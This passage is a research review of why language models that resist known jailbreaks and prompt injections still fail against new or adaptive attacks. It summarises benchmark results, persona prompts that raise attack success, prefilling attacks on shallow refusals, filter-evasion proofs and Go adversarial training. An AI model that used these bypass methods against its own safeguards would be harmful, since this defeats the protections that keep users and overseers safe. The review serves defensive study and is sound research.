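| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards. Added filters therefore do not explain the Claude models' lead. The table omits Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic says that model's results are not directly comparable because it was part of the competition that supplied the attacks.

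A low rate on this benchmark means that a model resists attacks people had already found, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker who studies that model. The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained did better against both Luna (93.8%) and Terra (45.0%) with only ten attempts, although the scenarios were different. GPT-5.5 had resisted every static AgentDojo attack in tests by Peters-Gill's group, but it failed about a fifth of the time on this benchmark.

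Other comparisons are difficult because companies publish different information. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection only for connectors, which link the model to outside services, and uses attacks the company already knew. The card also reports a robustness score, where higher is better, which can't be compared with Anthropic's rates for adaptive attacks.

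All these rates also go out of date quickly. The July comparison predates OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, and Anthropic has since released two newer models (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the section on prompt injection among the parts of their system card under review.

A newer model can be less robust than its predecessor. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, and in 29.7% against its successor, Mythos 5. The rate for Sonnet 5, from the same generation as Mythos 5, was 0.93%. When the interface was the screen, however, attacks succeeded more often against Sonnet 5 (2.25%) than against Mythos 5 (0.82%). A developer choosing a model for an agent would therefore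 need each model's rate on the interface and with the safeguards the agent will have.

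## Why robustness to known attacks has not extended to new ones

A model can resist most published jailbreaks and still fail almost every time against one of them. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn jailbreak papers into working software, then ran 30 attacks on ten models with the same harmful requests and judge throughout. For three OpenAI models, the average results hide large differences between attacks.

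| Share of requests answered | Average over 30 attacks | Least successful attack | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% |

An attacker who tried all 30 attacks on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, would succeed on at least 82% of the requests. Yet the model looks very robust on average. Half of the attacks never worked on it, and two others account for nearly half of its average attack success rate. The attack that did best against GPT-5.1 never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, so a test with one strong attack is a poor guide to how a model will do against others.

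Most of these attacks were public before OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, yet one from October 2024 still succeeded 78% of the time. An attack that researchers know well can still be new, in effect, to a model whose safety training contained nothing like it. Similarly, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *PIArena* that many defences against prompt injection looked effective when first published but much less so against more varied attacks and data.

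### The same attack with a different system prompt

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared three automated attacks, including PAIR, against seven open models in their default state. They then sent the same attack texts to the same models after adding a system prompt that described one of five personalities, such as outgoing or conscientious. The personality prompts had nothing to do with safety, and without an attack the models answered no harmful requests under any of them.

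In the most extreme case, one personality raised the success rate against Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%, or from 1 to 29 of 50 requests. A personality can also lower the rate, and one attack's success against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2%. The personality that had the largest effect on Llama 2 7B added only 4 percentage points when the attack was PAIR and none with the third attack, so whether a personality is safe depends on the attack.

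In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate above the default. If the six states, including the default, ranked in random order, this would happen in an average of 17.5 combinations, so the count is not evidence that the default is unusually safe. The size of the changes is much better evidence of fragility than their number.

Ordinary role prompts had similar effects. Park's group tested 15 that people had shared online, for roles such as translator or maths teacher. On Llama 2 13B, one attack succeeded 14% of the time by default and 4% to 64% of the time with the role prompts.

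The refusal direction may help explain this. Park and colleagues trained a probe to separate successful from failed attacks using the model's activations just before it replied. Across the default state and the five personalities, the average position along the probe's direction correlated strongly with the attack success rate (0.94). The correlation was weaker (0.61) when they applied the same probe to the role prompts. A system prompt might move a model closer to or further from refusing before the attack has any effect, but a correlation can't establish that.

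All seven models are old and have at most 13 billion parameters, so attack success rates may vary less on current models. The problem still matters for agents because the companies that build them write their own system prompts, and a success rate measured with the default prompt may not apply to their products.

### More attacks in training, but the same tricks

When a new attack appears, a developer can add it to the training data. However, Zorz (November 2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack. The news story covers an experiment from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

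He and colleagues started with two existing attackers trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each attacked a small open model on the 560 cases of AgentDyn, and the researchers kept every injection that worked. They then trained the model on each attacker's collection in two ways. In imitation training, the model learns to act on tampered data as it did on clean data. In reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

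The test used 40 cases from AgentDojo and three attacks not used in training: a fixed set of injections, the tree search TAP, and the evolutionary search that Nasr's group used. Both searches could make about 250 attempts per case. The last two columns give the success rate of whichever attack did best.

| Model and source of training attacks | Training cases broken | Attacks collected | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after imitation |
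|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 27.3% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE | 41.1% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke twice as many training cases as RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B. But after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the agent could still be hijacked in 19 of the 40 test cases, compared with 11 after training on RL-Hammer's. The other three comparisons between the two tools differ by only one or two cases, and one of them favours PISmith. He's group chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B in each of them, so the rates come from a stress test and do not estimate everyday risk.

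The number of successful attacks is a poor guide to their value as training data, but the experiment doesn't show that more training made agents worse. It compares the output of two different tools, not different amounts of the same data. The researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, collected the most attacks and produced the most robust agent in every comparison.

He and colleagues think the main difference is variety. An attacker that has found one good trick, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, can collect reward by repeating it in new words. To measure variety, they had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, and software reduced the descriptions to 32 basic strategies. Another model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained attacks the software had never seen. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while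 PIPETTE's reached about 0.60.

PIPETTE gets this variety by paying its attacker a bonus for new strategies:

bonus = success × (1 − E)

Success is 1 or 0, and E measures how well the strategies collected so far explain the new injection. A working injection that rewords an old trick might have an E of 0.9 and earn a bonus of 0.1, while one that uses an unfamiliar trick might have an E of 0.2 and earn 0.8. A failed injection earns nothing, so the attacker has no incentive to write text that is merely strange.

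Other work supports the idea that a more successful attacker does not necessarily use more varied attacks. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker in three runs with a reward for success alone, and its attacks became less diverse even as its success rate kept rising. The testing system for Google's Gemini 4 does reward new manipulation techniques, according to *AutoPI* (2026), but Google has published no figures on how many kinds of attack the system covers.

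He and colleagues do not claim that a lack of variety is the only cause. The collections also differ in size and in how the tools sampled the cases, and no one has checked the grading model against human judgement. Still, variety is the most plausible explanation for PIPETTE's lead, which is larger than the gap between the other two tools in three of the four comparisons.

The full version of PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. On the 40 difficult cases, the searches hijacked the trained agents at most 10% of the time, compared with up to 92.5% before training. But the searches used a small attacker model that had no information about PIPETTE. Knowing MELON's design helped the attacker that Nasr's group used against it, so PIPETTE may also do worse against an attacker that has studied it.

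### Abilities that safety training doesn't reach

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why a model might learn to resist one trick but not another with the same purpose. The first, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining gives a model many abilities that its much narrower safety training doesn't cover. For instance, a model might learn to read an unusual encoding from the internet without ever seeing a harmful request in that encoding during safety training. The second, competing objectives, is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and an attacker can write a prompt in which these goals conflict.

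Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in their own safety work. To test competing objectives, they gave GPT-4 formatting rules that ruled out the usual ways of refusing, and it answered 25% of the requests. When they reversed the rules to encourage refusal, it answered none, so the content of the rules mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

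The evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from a comparison of models. GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests when they were encoded in a certain way, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand them. GPT-4's extra ability had made a new attack possible. In a related result from 2026, Zhu's group found that stronger models lost less of their accuracy when questions were disguised.

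Claude 1.3 is the clearest example of narrow learning. All the role-play attacks failed against it, including one that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4. But Claude also refused a harmless request placed in the same role plays, so it had apparently learned to recognise the format more than the harm. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the study's 28 attacks still worked. The R2D2 model that refused commands and answered polite questions had probably learned a similar shortcut.

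These success rates are long out of date, but researchers still use the explanations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) says that models are prone to overfitting to the patterns in their safety training. The evidence from Wei's group is indirect, though, because the group could not inspect the commercial models' training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats both ideas as leading hypotheses and says that researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail.

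Competing objectives may be the harder problem to solve with more data. An agent has to use the information in an email while ignoring any instructions hidden there. If training makes it too cautious, it stops working whenever the data looks suspicious. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks had roughly this effect in He's experiment, where the share of ordinary tasks that Llama 3.1 8B completed fell from 40.2% to 15.5%.

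### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offer a more specific explanation, which is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. The probability of a harmful reply h to a request x is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁)

Suppose that training cuts the probability of the first token of a harmful reply from 0.5 to 0.0001 and leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.8. The probability of the full reply falls from 0.4 to 0.00008. But an attack that gets the first token in place raises it to 0.8. Many attacks that look nothing alike could work for this reason.

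Qi's group found that Llama 2 7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests. When they began its replies with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Training can therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to start with a refusal phrase. Consistent with this, the largest differences between models before and after safety training were in the first few tokens.

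They then trained the chat version of Llama 2 on 256 unnatural examples, in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows.

| Attack success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply begun with 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply begun with 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Changing the random sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG, the same requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
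| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The training almost completely stopped the attacks in the first two rows, which closely resemble the training examples. It also made attacks unlike those examples succeed less often. The smallest relative improvement was against GCG, which searches for a new way past whatever the model has learned.

Later methods extend safety further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses staged training that suppresses harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signs of recognising harm become clearer as a harmful answer continues. However, these signs are easiest to read when the software inserts a marker that normally opens a reply.

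Shallow alignment can't explain every failure. An agent that forwards a file to an attacker may never write anything that looks harmful, so learning to refuse later in the reply would not help. Shallow alignment also doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 stopped some jailbreaks completely and almost never stopped others, unless the attacks differ in how well they control the opening words of the reply.

### No complete list to train on

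*Position*, the 2025 critique of the field, points out that adversarial training for text has no agreed set of input changes to cover. So a developer can't tell whether the attacks used in training cover most possible attacks or almost none.

The number of combinations of attacks, system prompts and requests is a problem in itself. With 30 kinds of attack, 20 system prompts and 500 harmful requests, there are 300,000 cases to test, even if the wording of the attacks never varies. Training on a sample of these is enough only if the model learns something general from it. Defining which inputs are permitted would make robustness easier to measure, but experiments with the board game Go suggest that this would not be enough to make a model robust.

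### What happened in Go

A Go program has one goal, never has to decide whether to refuse a request, and faces only legal moves. On average, it also plays far better than any human. If training against known attacks produced general robustness anywhere, Go would be a likely place.

Wang and colleagues had earlier trained an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The attacker led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones that it failed to protect from capture. The attacker was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it, and people can easily learn to defend against the trick.

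Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In the first, KataGo's developer had added ring positions to the program's training games. In the second, the group ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. In the third, the group built a Go program on a transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. The group then trained new attackers against each defence. The table includes the amount of search because the defender plays better when it searches more moves ahead. KataGo is superhuman from about 64 search steps per move.

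| Defended program | New attack | Defender's search steps | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A different trick, with no ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
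| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against the attacks they were built for. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker, and in the nine-round series each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on. But the next attacker usually won again with a slightly different ring. People find these variations equally easy to deal with, but the program had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

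Attacking also took little computation. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computation used to train its victim, and the attacker with the new trick used 6%. During the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so a developer needs much more computation to find a new weakness than to fix a known one.

After the nine rounds, the defended program with 4,096 search steps lost only 4% of its games to the separately trained attacker, and further training did not help that attacker. The original KataGo had lost 97% of its games to the original attack at the same setting. But the final attacker of the series still won 42% of its games when the defended program searched much more deeply.

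Go shows that poor generalisation can be enough to produce this pattern without competing goals, shallow refusals or an undefined set of inputs. Those other causes may still matter in language models. Language models also learn from a much wider range of material than KataGo, which learns by playing against itself. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this self-play is part of the problem.

### Proofs that some defences must fail

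*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a mathematical limit on filters that judge a model's output by its meaning. A model can write computer programs, and Rice's theorem, a classic result in the theory of computation, shows that if some programs compute something with a given property and others don't, no procedure can sort every program correctly. Such a filter therefore can't judge every possible output correctly.

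This limit applies only to perfect filters. A filter could still be right almost every time on replies of ordinary length, or it could block whatever it can't judge and accept more false alarms. Glukhov's group also makes the more practical argument that a user could collect harmless answers and assemble them into a dangerous one, which no check on single replies can prevent. But a non-expert may not know which pieces to ask for or how they fit together.

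*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to study filters that have less computing power than the model they protect. An attacker can hide a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are hard. It shows that such filters can't protect some possible models, but it doesn't show that every current model is open to this attack.

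Wei's group had similarly argued from its experiments that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model itself. The proof about weak filters is compatible with this view, since it doesn't rule out a filter with as much computing power as the model, or safeguards that use the model's internal workings. The probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers reads the activations of the protected model, so the proof, which concerns outside filters, doesn't apply to it, although this doesn't make it secure. Neither argument affects CaMeL's guarantee for agents, which doesn't depend on recognising hostile text.

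### Evidence of progress

Newer models resist many more attacks. In Fang's tests, attacks succeeded on average less than half as often against GPT-5.1 as against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fixed disguises had almost stopped working on the Claude models that Franco tested in 2026, and a single attempt from Gray Swan's collection of injections succeeded against Claude Opus 5 only 0.2% of the time. These gains could come from general robustness or from training on more kinds of attack.

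A model's weak points often don't improve together, although we would expect them to if robustness were general. GPT-5.1's resistance ranged from complete to almost none. Fable 5.1 was weaker than Fable 5 against one-shot persuasion but stronger against tree search on child safety requests. Two GPT-5.6 models resisted every attack from older reinforcement learning methods but often failed against a better-trained attacker. These results are easier to explain if models have learned to resist a wider range of attacks than if they have become robust in general.

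The difference is one of degree, though. Qi's training examples helped against attacks they didn't resemble, and PIPETTE's agents resisted injections from different methods on a different benchmark. Training on varied enough examples can protect a model against some attacks unlike those examples. It is still unclear how far this protection extends, and attackers will look for attacks it doesn't stop.

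Longer reasoning is a better candidate for general robustness because it doesn't depend on a list of known attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without training them on attacks for the tasks tested. The success rates of a variety of attacks fell, in many cases towards zero. With more time to recheck its instructions, a model may identify text it shouldn't obey, whatever trick the text uses.

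More thinking improved robustness less when the rule was unclear, as it often is when a model must decide whether a request is misuse. An attacker could also target the reasoning, for example by getting the model to cut it short. When He's group added explicit checks to an agent's reasoning, the success rate of one unfamiliar attack fell only from 3.6% to 2.4%, although the agent completed many more of its users' tasks under attack. For Claude Opus 5 in the browser, the gain from extended thinking was small enough to be due to chance.

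*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how attack and defence improve with computation, using models trained for classification tasks. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Using more computation for an attack steadily raised its success rate, even against adversarially trained models. At every model size studied, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did.

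In the same experiments, larger models needed fewer attack examples to become robust, although training on each example took more compute. Howe's group suggests that defence might eventually gain the advantage if these trends continue as models grow. Extending this from classifiers to agents is a long extrapolation, because a classifier's attacker only has to change a label, while an agent's attacker can choose among many goals and many places to hide text.
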